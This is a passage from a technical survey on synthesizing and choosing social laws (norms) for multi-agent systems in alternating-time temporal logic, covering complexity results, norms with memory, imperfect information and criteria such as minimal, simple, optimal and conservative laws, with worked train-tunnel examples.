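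Without the arrow b→c, the graph no longer has a Hamiltonian cycle. Only three norms remain, which differ in what they allow at a, and all three fail. If the agent may go to only one of b and c, it never visits the other. If it may go to either, it can visit every vertex but may also leave one out.

The difficulty arises because prohibitions in different states depend on each other. Whether forbidding a→c helps depends on what the norm allows at b. The number of joint actions does not add to the difficulty, since there is only one agent.

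Because the objective is universal, adding prohibitions can never make it false, as long as every agent keeps at least one action. For such objectives the designer can search only dictatorships, which leave each agent exactly one action in each state. For the ban on crashes, this cuts the candidates for the trains from 43 million to 2¹⁶ = 65,536. The number is still exponential, and the Hamiltonian example shows that this restriction does not make the problem easy in general.

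### Why objectives without coalitions are easy

If the objective φ contains only propositions, as O₁ does, the designer can avoid the search. Van der Hoek and colleagues showed that both feasibility and synthesis then take polynomial time. The method is to check whether the original model satisfies

⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩□φ

at its initial state, which means that all the agents together could keep φ true forever. If they could, they have a joint strategy for it that depends only on the current state. The norm forbids every action that the strategy does not use. Conversely, if any norm is effective, then every lawful run keeps φ true. These are also runs of the original model, so the formula was true there.

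For O₁, the model checker finds that the trains can stay within the eight crash-free states forever. It might use the strategy "always idle", which keeps the trains in the same state, and the method would then produce β₂, the ban on all movement. A program can find a less restrictive law with little extra computation. It only needs to ensure that every permitted joint action leads back into the safe set, so it can choose the prohibitions for each state separately, which isn't possible in the Hamiltonian problem. In q₅, for example, any of the five safe combinations of prohibitions works.

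The method fails once the objective mentions abilities. Consider a building with an emergency alarm, where p means that the alarm has sounded. The designer wants the alarm to stay silent but wants agent i to remain able to set it off:

¬p ∧ ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇p.

Agent i can *wait*, which changes nothing, or *press*, which sets off the alarm (p). In the original model, i can wait forever, and at every moment it could still press. The test formula ⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩□(¬p ∧ ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇p) is therefore true, and the method classifies the objective as feasible. But the norm it produces forbids *press*, which removes the ability that the objective requires. No norm can achieve this objective in any model, because if p is false in every state that the agents can lawfully reach, i has no lawful way to make it true.

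The method goes wrong because it evaluates ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇p in the original model, whereas effectiveness requires the formula to be true after the designer has deleted the forbidden actions. It can also miss a norm that works. Without a law, the eastbound train cannot guarantee that it will ever be in the tunnel alone, so by this method no norm could give it that guarantee. But *West* does so in every reachable state, as the table shows.

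### Searching for laws written as formulas

The guess-and-check argument relies on the limited length of a norm given as a list of states. The conditions in a SLAM law are formulas, which can be arbitrarily long, so it is not obvious that a short law works whenever any law does. Galimullin and Kuijer proved that it does, and that synthesis remains NP-complete.

A condition in a law can treat two states differently only if some SLAM formula is true in one and false in the other. The states of a model therefore fall into groups that satisfy the same formulas, and any law, however long, must allow or forbid an action for a whole group at once. Galimullin and Kuijer show that if any formula distinguishes two states, one of polynomial size does too. They use these short formulas to describe each group. They can then replace a long condition with the descriptions of the groups where it allows the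 action, joined by "or". The new law has the same effect and is short enough to guess.

Galimullin and Kuijer find the descriptions with a variation of the Paige–Tarjan algorithm, a standard method for sorting the states of a system into groups. It first groups states in which the same propositions are true. It then splits any group whose members lead to different groups, until no group needs splitting. Each split yields a formula that distinguishes the new groups. Later formulas reuse earlier ones, so Galimullin and Kuijer count each repeated part only once when measuring length.

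The grouping must account for the names of actions, which ordinary ATL ignores. Suppose a robot stands at one of two junctions that satisfy the same propositions. At one, *left* leads to a charger and *right* to a wall. At the other, the directions are reversed. ATL cannot distinguish the junctions, because the robot can reach a charger in one step from either. But a law that forbids *left* removes this ability at only one junction, so SLAM can distinguish them. The names matter only for agents with a meaningful choice. If both directions led to a charger, the names would make no difference.

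In the train example, the propositions already distinguish all nine states, so the algorithm stops at its first step and conditions about abilities add nothing. Such conditions help when the same propositions hold in two states but the agents can achieve different things from them.

SLAM synthesis can also involve finding several laws at once. A designer could ask for two laws, X₁ and X₂, that each keep the trains safe and moving, where X₁ makes E give way when both trains are waiting and X₂ makes W give way. The laws *west* and *east* would be a solution. SLAM synthesis is NP-hard because it can encode 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values satisfies a list of clauses with three literals each, where a literal is a variable or its negation.

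Letting updates grant actions as well as revoke them does not raise the complexity either. Galimullin and colleagues proved that, for ATL-D, it is NP-complete to decide whether some update within a given size bound makes a formula true. Galimullin and Kuijer expect synthesis to become far harder when laws can refer to the past or when the designer wants a single law that works in every model.

### Learning a norm from recorded behaviour

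All these methods start from a complete model. If other organisations supply the agents, the designer may have only records of what happened. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) studies the problem of finding a norm from such records. Its example is a traffic authority that wants to prevent collisions. The authority cannot just forbid collisions, because no driver controls them directly. But the data may show that collisions always happen at very high speed, which suggests a speed limit.

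Dell'Anna and colleagues proved that finding a norm that separates good behaviour from bad is NP-complete, whether the norm is a prohibition or an obligation. The input is a set of *traces*, which are finite sequences of states. Each trace is labelled good or bad according to whether the behaviour met the system's objective. The norm consists of a condition that brings it into force, a state that it prohibits or requires, and a deadline that ends it. Agents must violate the norm on every bad trace and obey it on every good one.

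They use 3-SAT for the hardness proof. Their traces include a state s that triggers the prohibition and a state t that it prohibits. Going from s to t is a violation unless the trace passes through a deadline state in between. For each variable xᵢ there are two further states, uᵢ for "true" and vᵢ for "false", and the labels force exactly one of them to be a deadline. A clause such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes the good trace

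s, u₁, v₂, u₃, t.

The agents obey the norm on this trace only if at least one of the three middle states is a deadline, which means at least one part of the clause is true. A norm that classifies every trace correctly therefore yields an assignment that satisfies every clause, and vice versa.

The problem stays NP-complete if the designer allows a set of norms up to a given size, and also if the designer already has a norm that users accept and wants the smallest change that makes it fit the data.

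Sometimes no norm of this kind can separate the good traces from the bad ones. Suppose the trace s₁, s₂, s₃ is good and s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃ is bad, perhaps because a robot can block a doorway for one step without harm but causes a delay if it stays for two. If the longer trace violates such a norm, so does the shorter one, because repeating s₁ adds no new state and no new order. To separate them, the designer would have to record more, such as how long the robot has been in the doorway.

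A norm that fits the traces also gives a weaker assurance than an effective law, because it accounts only for recorded behaviour, while effectiveness covers every lawful run of the model. If all the recorded collisions happened at high speed, the speed limit fits the data perfectly but may not prevent collisions at low speed. Drivers may also respond to the limit by driving differently, and the old traces cannot show how.

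### Tools and the sizes they handle

General ATL model checkers have existed for years, but software for social laws is scarcer. Galimullin and colleagues name three general checkers, MCMAS, STV and VITAMIN, and report that researchers have used ATL and its extension with knowledge to verify electronic voting protocols, autonomous submarines and smart contracts. These applications check properties of a given system.

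Kaźmierczak, Pedersen and Ågotnes, in *NORMC*, describe a program that checks norms against objectives in CTL, the older language that has only the quantifiers "on every run" and "on some run". The program can also test what happens if only some agents obey. Its 228 lines of Haskell, written in 2012 for teaching and exploration, leave out the standard techniques for compressing large models.

In the test case, four researchers at a conference share a printer, two scanners and three computers, and take turns to pick up or release them. Each of the six devices is either free or held by one of the four researchers, and it is always one researcher's turn, so the model has 5⁶ × 4 = 62,500 states. It has 470,596 transitions. The program handled this model even without optimisation. However, because the researchers take turns, the model avoids the rapid growth in joint actions that makes ATL models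 so large.

The objective was for every researcher to repeatedly hold all the devices they need at the same time. An earlier paper claimed that a norm secures this if three particular researchers obey it and everyone follows some basic rules. Kaźmierczak and colleagues found the claim false when their program produced an eight-step loop in which all four researchers obey every rule but keep picking up some devices and releasing others, so nobody ever has a full set. Like β₃, the original norm worked only if researchers made progress, but it did not require them to. A further rule repaired the law by requiring researchers to keep the devices they hold until they have all they need.

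The most promising way to search for a law is to translate the problem for software that already solves hard problems in industry. In their 2026 paper on the cost of social laws, Wu and colleagues translate the meaning of ATL formulas into *integer linear constraints*, which are inequalities between sums of whole-number variables. Each action in each state gets a variable that is 1 if the law forbids the action and 0 if not. The train example would need 32 such variables for its crash-free states. For the law to be reasonable, the variables for each train's two actions in a state must add up to at most 1. To rule out a crash from q₅, the variables for the two trains' *move* actions there must add up to at least 1.

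Wu and colleagues go beyond feasibility and look for the law that best balances benefit and cost. Finding it is complete for FPᴺᴾ, the class of functions that a polynomial-time program can compute with calls to a solver for NP problems. They support their method with proofs and examples. Translating the problem into integer constraints doesn't remove the exponential worst case, but solvers for such constraints often handle large practical problems well, and any improvement in these solvers also speeds up the search for laws.

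## Laws that depend on history or on what agents know

The norms described so far depend only on the current state, but many ordinary rules depend on what happened earlier. Alechina and colleagues mention a ban on experiments before ethical approval and a limit on the number of support requests in a given period. Unless the model's states record the approval, the laboratory may be in the same state before and after it. A norm that depends only on the current state must then either allow the experiment before approval or forbid it even afterwards.

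The designer can sometimes solve the problem by adding a proposition such as "approved" to the model, but must know in advance which past events the law depends on. A *dynamic norm* has its own memory, and a program that searches for such a norm also determines what that memory must record.

### Norms with a memory

A dynamic norm is a finite machine with three parts:

- a finite set of memory states, one of which is the starting point;
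- an output rule, which gives the forbidden actions for each combination of memory state and current state of the model;
- an update rule, which gives the next memory state for each such combination.

Computer scientists call this a Mealy machine. A norm without memory is the special case with a single memory state.

Alechina and colleagues give the example of a norm that forbids agent j to perform action a once the proposition p has been true twice. Its memory states m₀, m₁ and m₂ count the occurrences of p:

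| Memory | Forbidden | Next memory if p is false | Next memory if p is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₀ | nothing | m₀ | m₁ |
| m₁ | nothing | m₁ | m₂ |
| m₂ | a, for agent j | m₂ | m₂ |

Suppose p is true in the first and third states of a run. The memory is m₀ in the first state, m₁ in the second and third, and m₂ from the fourth onwards. Agent j may therefore still perform a in the third state, when p occurs for the second time. For the ban to start at once, the output rule must also forbid a when the memory is m₁ and p is true.

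A limit of five support requests a day needs only six memory states per customer, one for each count from zero to five, with the count reset each morning. A limit of five requests in *any* sixty consecutive steps needs far more, because the memory must record when the customer made each recent request. If a customer can make one request per step, there are 5,006,386 ways to place five requests in the last 59 steps. Each needs its own memory state, since they allow new requests at different times. In both cases, each request must be recorded as a proposition in the next state, because the machine reads states, not actions.

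To implement a dynamic norm, the designer pairs every state of the model with every memory state. Each pair has a fixed list of forbidden actions, so the dynamic norm becomes an ordinary norm on a larger game model. An ordinary model checker can then check it.

Several dynamic norms can apply at once, and an action is available only if none of them forbids it. Alechina and colleagues do not require that agents always have an available action, so the designer has to add reasonableness as a condition on the whole set of norms. For example, *west* and *east* are each reasonable, but together they leave neither train an action when both are waiting.

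### What memory makes possible

Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, prove that some objectives need a dynamic norm. In their example, a producer can serve one customer at a time, and two customers each ask again as soon as they have received their goods. The objective is that every request eventually succeeds. When both customers are waiting, a norm without memory can forbid the producer to serve the first, forbid it to serve the second, or forbid neither. Either ban leaves one customer waiting forever, and with no ban the producer may still serve the same customer every time. A dynamic norm with two memory states solves the problem by making the producer alternate.

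Memory also changes the problem that made the search for static norms hard. In the graph with the arrows a→b, a→c, b→a and c→a, no static norm ensures that the agent visits every vertex, because the norm must treat every visit to a the same way. A dynamic norm can send the agent to b on one visit and to c on the next. With memory, the objective requires only a route from the start that reaches every vertex, possibly with repeats, instead of a Hamiltonian cycle. An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether such a route exists.

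A dynamic norm with two memory states can give the trains the right of way in turn. It applies *west* the first time both trains are waiting, *east* the next time, and so on. The two laws agree in every other state, so the trains stay safe and keep moving.

### The cost of finding a dynamic norm

Huang and colleagues proved that synthesizing dynamic norms is EXPTIME-complete for objectives in CTL, which cannot mention coalitions. Their norms forbid joint actions, as coalitional norms do. The guess-and-check method used for norms without memory fails here because a dynamic norm may need exponentially many memory states, so writing down the guess can take exponential time.

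Their algorithm unfolds the model into an infinite tree that contains all its runs. A dynamic norm prunes this tree, and it may cut different branches at two points where the model is in the same state. The algorithm builds an automaton that accepts the pruned trees in which the objective is true, then tests whether the automaton accepts any tree. The result also shows that a norm never needs more than an exponential number of memory states.

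Alechina and colleagues allow objectives in the richer language ATL\*. Their main example has two agents. Agent 1 can only *wait*, while agent 2 can *wait* or *ask*. If both wait, the next state is one of rest, and if agent 2 asks, the next state is one of work. Neither proposition is true at the start. The objective is that agent 1 gets two moments of rest after every moment of work:

⟨⟨1⟩⟩□(work → ○(rest ∧ ○rest)).

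Without a norm, agent 2 can ask at every step and agent 1 never rests. A static norm can achieve the objective only by forbidding *ask* in both the work state and the rest state, so agent 2 can ask at most once, as its very first action. A dynamic norm with two memory states lets agent 2 go on asking:

| Memory | Current state | Agent 2 may | Next memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₀ | start or rest | wait or ask | m₀ |
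| m₀ | work | wait | m₁ |
| m₁ | rest | wait | m₀ |

After agent 2 asks, it has to wait in the work state and again in the first rest state. In the second rest state it can ask again. The norm printed in the paper has three memory states but does not achieve the objective, because it does not forbid *ask* until one step after work appears, so agent 2 can ask twice in a row.

To find such norms automatically, Alechina and colleagues add a player, agent 0, whose actions are lists of prohibitions. A strategy for agent 0 picks a list at every point of a run, depending on what has happened so far. A dynamic norm does the same, so they can find a norm by searching for a strategy.

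Ordinary ATL\* cannot express this search. In a formula such as ⟨⟨0⟩⟩⟨⟨1⟩⟩φ, the second operator releases agent 0 from its chosen strategy. The extension *ATL\* with strategy context* keeps earlier strategies in force while later operators add new ones. The objective is then that agent 0 has a strategy to which agent 1 can add one of its own, so that together they guarantee the two moments of rest. The controllers described earlier also turn a norm into a strategy, but only for objectives without coalition operators.

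In the published construction, agent 0's prohibitions take effect one step after it chooses them, whereas a dynamic norm can respond to the current state. Agent 0 therefore cannot forbid anything in the initial state, and the method can miss a norm that exists. Splitting each step in two corrects this by letting agent 0 set the prohibitions before the other agents act. This doubles the number of steps but leaves the complexity bounds unchanged.

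### Permissions and prohibitions

The bounds depend on how often the objective switches between "there is" and "for every". A strategic permission has one switch, because there must be a norm and a strategy for A that succeed for every behaviour of the others. A strategic prohibition has two, because there must be a norm such that, for every strategy of A, there is some behaviour of the others that avoids φ.

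With k switches, the method runs in (k+1)-EXPTIME, where k+1 is the height of the tower of exponentials in the time bound. Permissions are therefore in 2EXPTIME and prohibitions in 3EXPTIME. Alechina and colleagues conjecture that the general bound cannot be improved, but do not prove it. Checking an ATL\* formula against a given model is already 2EXPTIME-complete, so by this measure, finding a norm for a permission is no harder than checking one.

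The bound for prohibitions covers all their combinations with "and" and "or". A single prohibition, ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, is much easier. If φ is false on at least one run of the model, a norm can bind the members of A to the actions they take on that run and leave everyone else free. A then has only one lawful strategy, and the others can respond in a way that produces the run, so A cannot force φ. If φ is true on every run, no norm can make the prohibition hold, because norms only remove runs. The designer therefore only has to check whether φ is false on some run, which takes polynomial memory.

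This solution leaves the members of A no choices. In the city that wants to prevent road races, it would prescribe the delinquents' every move. The problem is hard when the designer also wants to protect some abilities, or to restrain several coalitions at once. Restricting one coalition can give another new powers, as in the example of the robots in the two aisles.

### Removing norms

A new objective can conflict with existing norms, as when a general speed limit also slows ambulances. The designer may then prefer to repeal norms rather than add another. Alechina and colleagues proved that deciding whether some set of repeals achieves an ATL\* objective is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the objective. Their algorithm tries every subset of the norms, so ten norms require up to 1,024 checks.

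The earlier rule about whose actions a norm removes can shorten this search when the objective is that coalition A can force a fixed temporal goal. The designer can keep every norm that binds only agents outside A, since it cannot take that ability away, and repeal every norm that binds only members of A, since it cannot have created the ability. The search then covers only norms that bind both members and outsiders. If a city has one such norm among ten, two checks are enough.

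### Recognising the norm in force

An agent that joins a running system may not know the current norm. Huang and colleagues assume that the newcomer has a list of possible norms and sees part of the state but not the norm's memory. The newcomer has to infer the norm from how the system behaves.

In one example, many customers compete for one producer. One norm makes the producer serve them in a fixed rotation, and another makes it serve them in the order of their requests. If everyone asks at the start and asks again after being served, both norms produce the same order forever, and a newcomer can never tell which norm is in force. If the newcomer may cancel its request and ask again, it can lose its place when customers are served in order of request, but not when they are served in rotation. After at least two cancellations, the order of service can reveal the norm.

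Huang and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the newcomer is certain to recognise the norm eventually, whatever the newcomer does. The algorithm follows two runs that look the same to the newcomer, one under the actual norm and one under another candidate. Recognition is certain unless such a pair of runs can continue for ever.

Deciding whether the newcomer recognises the norm on *at least one* run is PSPACE-complete. The program has to keep track of every situation that fits what the newcomer has seen. Huang and colleagues take a positive answer to mean that a newcomer can find out the norm by acting cleverly. But whether such a run occurs may also depend on what the other agents do. In ATL terms, their condition corresponds to an ability of all the agents together, whereas the newcomer can be sure of finding out the norm only if it has that ability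 on its own.

### Laws that agents can follow with limited sight

An agent that knows a norm may still be unable to tell what the norm currently forbids. Huang and colleagues require that, in the model before the norm is applied, an agent can distinguish any two states in which it has different actions available. If agents are to obey a norm by themselves, the same must hold for permitted actions, so the norm must forbid an agent the same actions in any two situations it cannot distinguish.

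Limits on what agents know can rule out every static solution. Suppose each train driver sees only the position of their own train. A norm that drivers can follow must then allow E the same actions whenever it is waiting, whether the tunnel is empty or occupied. For traffic to flow, the norm must let each train approach the entrance and let a waiting train enter. Both trains may then arrive and enter together, so no static norm that drivers can follow keeps the trains both safe and moving.

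A dynamic norm can solve the problem by setting a timetable. In the first three steps, E moves to the entrance, into the tunnel and out again, while W idles away from the tunnel. W then does the same while E idles, and the cycle repeats. To follow the timetable, each driver needs only a clock. A signal at the entrance that shows whether the other train is waiting or in the tunnel would also solve the problem, because the drivers could then follow *west* without a timetable.

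If the system enforces a norm by disabling actions, agents do not need to know in advance what is forbidden. But the disabled actions can reveal information, just as granted actions did for the robots with the oxygen tank. For example, a driver who finds that the train will not move can infer that the tunnel is occupied.

### Objectives about knowledge

In some systems, the designer is concerned with what agents find out. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge's *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time* adds knowledge operators to ATL to form alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL). The formula K_i φ means that agent i knows φ, and it is true if φ holds in every state that i cannot distinguish from the current one.

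Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge (2005), in *Knowledge and social laws*, combine this language with social laws. The objective of a law can then refer to what agents know or do not know, to one agent's ability to inform another, or to how an agent should behave if it knows something. With the earlier symbol ℓ(α) for "α is legal", examples of the three kinds are:

- ¬K_i p ∧ ¬K_i ¬p: agent i does not know whether p is true;
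- ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇K_b p: agent a can make sure that b eventually knows p;
- K_i p → ¬ℓ(α): if agent i knows p, the law forbids α.

A law with the first kind of objective, keeping p private from i, can defeat itself. Suppose a hospital clerk must not learn which patients have a certain disease, and opening a patient's record would show whether the patient has it. If a norm forbids the clerk to open only the records of patients with the disease, a clerk who knows the norm can infer the diagnosis when the system refuses to open a record. The norm therefore has to forbid the clerk to open the record of any patient whose diagnosis the clerk does not already know, including the many who do not have the disease.

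The clerk can also follow this broader rule without knowing anyone's diagnosis. If a norm forbids an agent the same actions in all situations that the agent can't tell apart, the agent learns nothing from which of its own actions are forbidden. It may still learn something from the behaviour of others who obey the law. For instance, under the timetable, E's driver always knows where W is without seeing it, so the timetable would violate an objective that keeps W's position private.

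Such knowledge depends on assuming that others obey. Lomuscio and Sergot introduce an operator for what an agent would know if it assumed that a given group was functioning as intended. When both trains are waiting, a driver who assumes that W obeys *west* knows that W will be in the tunnel at the next step, which the driver would not know without this assumption.

Agents can also pursue knowledge as a goal. In *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals*, van der Hoek and Wooldridge show how to find plans a group can use to achieve such a goal, by treating planning as a model-checking problem in ATEL.

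### Strategies an agent can actually carry out

Knowledge also affects what an agent can do, and ATEL does not fully account for this. *Constructive Knowledge* gives the example of a robber in front of a safe whose code he does not know. The code is part of the state, and a strategy in ATEL may pick a different action in every state. The robber therefore has a strategy in which he enters the correct code whatever it is, so the formula "the robber can open the safe" is true.

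A *uniform* strategy prescribes the same action in all states that the agent cannot distinguish. Requiring uniformity excludes the strategy that always types the correct code, but it still allows "type 23087, whatever the state", which also opens the safe. The robber knows that some strategy of this kind works, since one of the codes must be correct, but he does not know which. To express that he really can open the safe, the logic has to require a single uniform strategy that succeeds in every state he considers possible.

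For a fixed temporal goal, this requirement can only reduce what a coalition can force. A strategic prohibition that holds in ordinary ATL therefore still holds when agents have limited information. A strategic permission may fail, because the agents may not know how to use the ability the law is supposed to protect.

Ignorance can also make a prohibition true without any ban on actions. The owner of the safe can leave the keypad unlocked as long as the code stays secret. But the prohibition fails as soon as the robber learns the code, even though no action or norm has changed. If the prohibition is to last, the law must also include the objective of keeping the code secret.

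### Where no algorithm works

*Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every model and every ATL formula, whether the formula is true when agents see only part of the state but remember everything they have seen. Researchers had announced this result earlier, based on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis. The proof shows how such agents can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. An algorithm that checked these formulas could therefore decide whether an arbitrary program runs for ever, which no algorithm can do.

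With a single agent, a program can summarise the past by the set of states the agent considers possible, and a finite model has only finitely many such sets. When several agents see different things, each one's best action may depend on what the others have seen, what they believe it has seen, and so on. In general, no finite summary captures all of this.

The problem becomes decidable if agents cannot remember the past, because they then have only finitely many uniform strategies and a program can try them all. If agents have full memory, decidability requires some other restriction. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove that checking is decidable for systems with hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything those below it see. A warehouse has this structure if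 a supervisor sees the whole floor, a foreman sees one aisle, and a robot sees only its own place in that aisle. The two train drivers who see only their own trains lack this structure, because neither sees everything the other sees.

Berthon and colleagues also prove that ATL\* with strategy context is decidable in hierarchical cases. Alechina and colleagues use this logic to search for dynamic norms, so their method may extend to agents with imperfect information, provided that the added player who sets the prohibitions also fits into the hierarchy.

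## Choosing among laws that work

Millions of norms prevent the eastbound train E and the westbound train W from crashing in the tunnel, so effectiveness alone does not determine which one to choose. Researchers have proposed several other standards, which lead to different choices in the train example.

Four laws are enough to show this. Here, a prohibition forbids one train from taking one action in one state. O₁ is the objective that the trains never crash, and O₃ also requires that each train be able to keep moving.

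| Law | What it requires | Prohibitions | Achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| *west* | a train in the tunnel must leave, no train may enter an occupied tunnel, and W goes first if both are waiting | 8 | O₃ |
| *lean* | a train in the tunnel must leave if the other is waiting, and W goes first if both are waiting | 4 | O₃ |
| *shuttle* | both trains move at every step, except that E idles if both are waiting | 16 | O₃ |
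| *halt* | neither train may leave its starting position | 2 | only O₁ |

### Minimal laws

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, call an effective law *minimal* if no effective law forbids only part of what it forbids. By this standard *west* is too strict for O₃, because *lean* is effective with only half of *west*'s prohibitions. *Lean* lets a train stop in the tunnel while nobody is waiting, and it lets a waiting train enter at the moment the other leaves. *Lean* is minimal, because if the designer dropped any of its four prohibitions, the trains could crash or E could be left waiting forever.

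The argument for minimal laws is that agents with more options can adapt more easily when their goals or surroundings change. But a prohibition that is redundant when everyone obeys may matter when someone disobeys. If W illegally stops in the tunnel while E is waiting, *west* keeps E outside, whereas *lean* lets E enter the tunnel.

There is often more than one minimal law. The mirror image of *lean*, in which E goes first, is also minimal. For O₁ alone, *halt* is minimal too, since a crash would become possible if the designer let either train leave. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz exclude laws like *halt* by requiring that agents be able to reach their goals.

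They prove that deciding whether a law stays useful when the designer lifts one particular prohibition is NP-hard. In the game models used for ATL, a single run of a model checker settles the same question. The problem is harder in their model because each agent plans from only its own local state, so the designer has to find out whether any plan works despite this limited information. In the special case where each agent only needs to be able to follow a plan fixed in advance, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimal law by forbidding only the actions that would prevent the other agent from following its plan.

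Even with full information, checking whether a law is minimal can be hard. Wu and colleagues (2011) prove that the check is co-NP-complete for norms that forbid joint actions. Testing prohibitions one at a time is not enough, because removing several together may preserve the objective even when removing any one of them violates it. Suppose the objective is that two companies have the same right to use a lift, and the law bans both. Removing either ban alone violates the objective, but removing both satisfies it. For universal objectives such as O₁, the one-at-a-time test is enough, because if removing one prohibition violates the objective, removing others as well cannot restore it.

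### Simple laws

A law with few prohibitions may still be difficult to follow. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give the example of a rule that lets drivers overtake unless a vehicle is approaching. At night, with poor headlamps, a ban on overtaking may be better because drivers can obey it without judging whether a vehicle is approaching.

The definition of simplicity groups an agent's states into classes, where states belong to the same class if the law permits the same actions in them. One law is *simpler* than another if its classes can be formed by merging some of the other law's classes. A law is *simple* if no effective law is simpler.

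Leaving aside the crash state, *lean* requires E's driver to distinguish three classes of states: those where both trains are waiting, those where E is in the tunnel while W waits, and all others. W's driver has to distinguish two. Under *shuttle*, E's driver only needs to know whether both trains are waiting, and W's driver needs no sensors. No effective law for O₃ is simpler than *shuttle*, because a simpler law would have to permit each train the same actions in every state. It would either let both trains always move, so they could crash, or never let one of them move, so that train would be stuck.

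*Shuttle* has four times as many prohibitions as *lean* and leaves the drivers no choice. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz find the same conflict for robots on a circular track, where no law is both minimal and simple. Each robot can see two stations in either direction. The law "always move clockwise" is simple but not minimal. A minimal law lets a robot stop if the station behind it is free and reverse if the next two stations behind it are free, but robots need sensors to obey it. For robots on a square grid, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz find a law that is both minimal and simple.

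The simplest laws, which permit each agent the same actions in every state, are also hard to find. Deciding whether a useful one exists is NP-hard, even for two agents with one goal each. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if agents can affect the results of each other's actions only by blocking one another, and if the number of actions available in every state is small.

### Optimal laws

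Both standards take the objective as fixed, but a designer may have several objectives and be willing to give some up. *Optimal Social Laws* (Ågotnes and Wooldridge, 2010) assigns a value to each objective, expressed as a CTL formula, and a cost to each restriction. An *optimal* law maximises the total value of the objectives it achieves minus the total cost of its restrictions.

Suppose that O₁ is worth 20, O₃ is worth 8, and each prohibition subtracts 5 from a law's score. *Lean* then scores 28 − 20 = 8 and *halt* scores 20 − 10 = 10, so *halt*, which stops all traffic, is optimal. If O₃ is worth 12 instead of 8, *lean* scores 12 and becomes optimal. The choice therefore depends on numbers that the designer has to supply.

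Wu and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to ATL, where finding an optimal law is FPᴺᴾ-complete. They also prove that a list of formulas with numerical weights can represent any valuation a designer might have, provided it gives the same value to any two models that no ATL formula distinguishes.

### Conservative laws

In *Conservative Social Laws*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge start from the idea that people accept a law more readily if it changes little. A *conservative* law is an effective law that minimises the distance between the original system and the system under the law. Which laws are conservative therefore depends on how the designer measures distance.

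The most direct measure of a law's distance from the status quo is the number of transitions it deletes. *Halt* deletes three, since it leaves only one of the four joint actions in the initial state. A law in this framework can also delete single transitions, so another law can achieve O₁ by deleting the three that lead to a crash. Both laws are equally distant from the status quo by this measure, although *Halt* ends all traffic and the other law prevents only accidents.

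Another measure counts lost *features*, which are formulas true of the original system that the designer would like to keep. If the features are that each train can reach the tunnel on some run, *halt* loses both, while the other law keeps them. Features can also decide between minimal laws. In the original system, E can enter at the next step whenever both trains are waiting. *Lean* removes this possibility but its mirror image preserves it, so a designer who lists it as a feature will choose the mirror image.

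Features can also form a hierarchy, in which the distance is the rank of the most important feature lost. In the paper's example, an administrator lends a laptop to a director or to teachers. The most important feature is that the laptop can always get back to the administrator. A law that removes this feature counts as a bigger change than one that removes all the others together.

Under the measure that counts features, adding restrictions can bring a system closer to the status quo, although Ågotnes and colleagues state that the measure is monotone, meaning that this never happens. One counterexample uses the feature "if the director can get the laptop next, so can a teacher". A ban on lending to teachers makes it false, but a further ban on lending to the director makes it true again, because now nobody can get the laptop. The stricter law therefore counts as no change. The claim holds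 for features that stay false once a law has made them false, such as the existence of a run that reaches the tunnel.

Finding a conservative law is NP-hard for all the paper's measures, since it includes finding an effective law. When the measure counts features, a program needs only about log |F| calls to a solver for NP problems, where |F| is the number of features. It does a binary search on the number of features lost, using each call to check whether some effective law loses at most a given number. Ågotnes and colleagues left a detailed complexity analysis for future work.

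### Law design as a covering problem

If finding the smallest law takes too much computation, a designer may settle for one that is close to the smallest. In *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, Shi and Naumov (2025) show how close an efficient method can get when all agents act once, at the same time.

In one example, factories a, b and c must each dump waste into a river on one day of every three-day cycle. The fish survive if two factories dump on the same day, but not if all three do. A law that assigns each factory its own day needs six bans. Three bans are enough if the law stops a from dumping on day 1, b on day 2 and c on day 3.

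A law prevents the harm if every harmful joint action contains at least one banned action. Finding such a law is the *vertex cover* problem for hypergraphs, in which the actions are points, each harmful joint action is a set of points, and the task is to pick at least one point from every set. Known algorithms find a cover at most n times as large as the smallest, where n is the number of agents. Shi and Naumov prove that improving on the factor n by any fixed amount is NP-hard, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved but widely used hypothesis in complexity theory.

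The guarantee is weak when there are many agents. Even for the three factories, it allows a law three times the size of the smallest one, which means nine bans and would forbid all dumping. The definition permits this because it does not require a law to be reasonable. The designer can avoid such a law by starting from one that leaves everyone an action, such as the law with six bans, and only removing bans.

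Shi and Naumov also consider a weaker goal, a *gap-free* law, under which someone is responsible whenever the harm occurs. Banning a from dumping on day 1 is enough to achieve this. If all three factories dump on day 1, a has broken the law. If they all dump on another day, b and c are responsible, because either could have saved the fish by choosing day 1. This law leaves the factories free to negotiate, but it no longer guarantees that the fish survive. Shi and Naumov prove their results and report no experiments.

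### When agents can misstate their costs

To choose an optimal law, the designer must know what each restriction costs the agents. If the designer asks the agents and compensates them, they have a reason to exaggerate those costs. Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the law as something the designer buys at an auction.

They assume that each agent i has a private cost for every action it gives up, the same for all its actions. The designer knows only the probability distribution of this cost, independent of the other agents' costs. Let Fᵢ(x) be the probability that the cost is at most x, and let fᵢ(x) be the density at x. Each agent reports a cost xᵢ. The designer then chooses the law that maximises

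value of the law − Σᵢ λᵢ(xᵢ) × (number of i's prohibitions),

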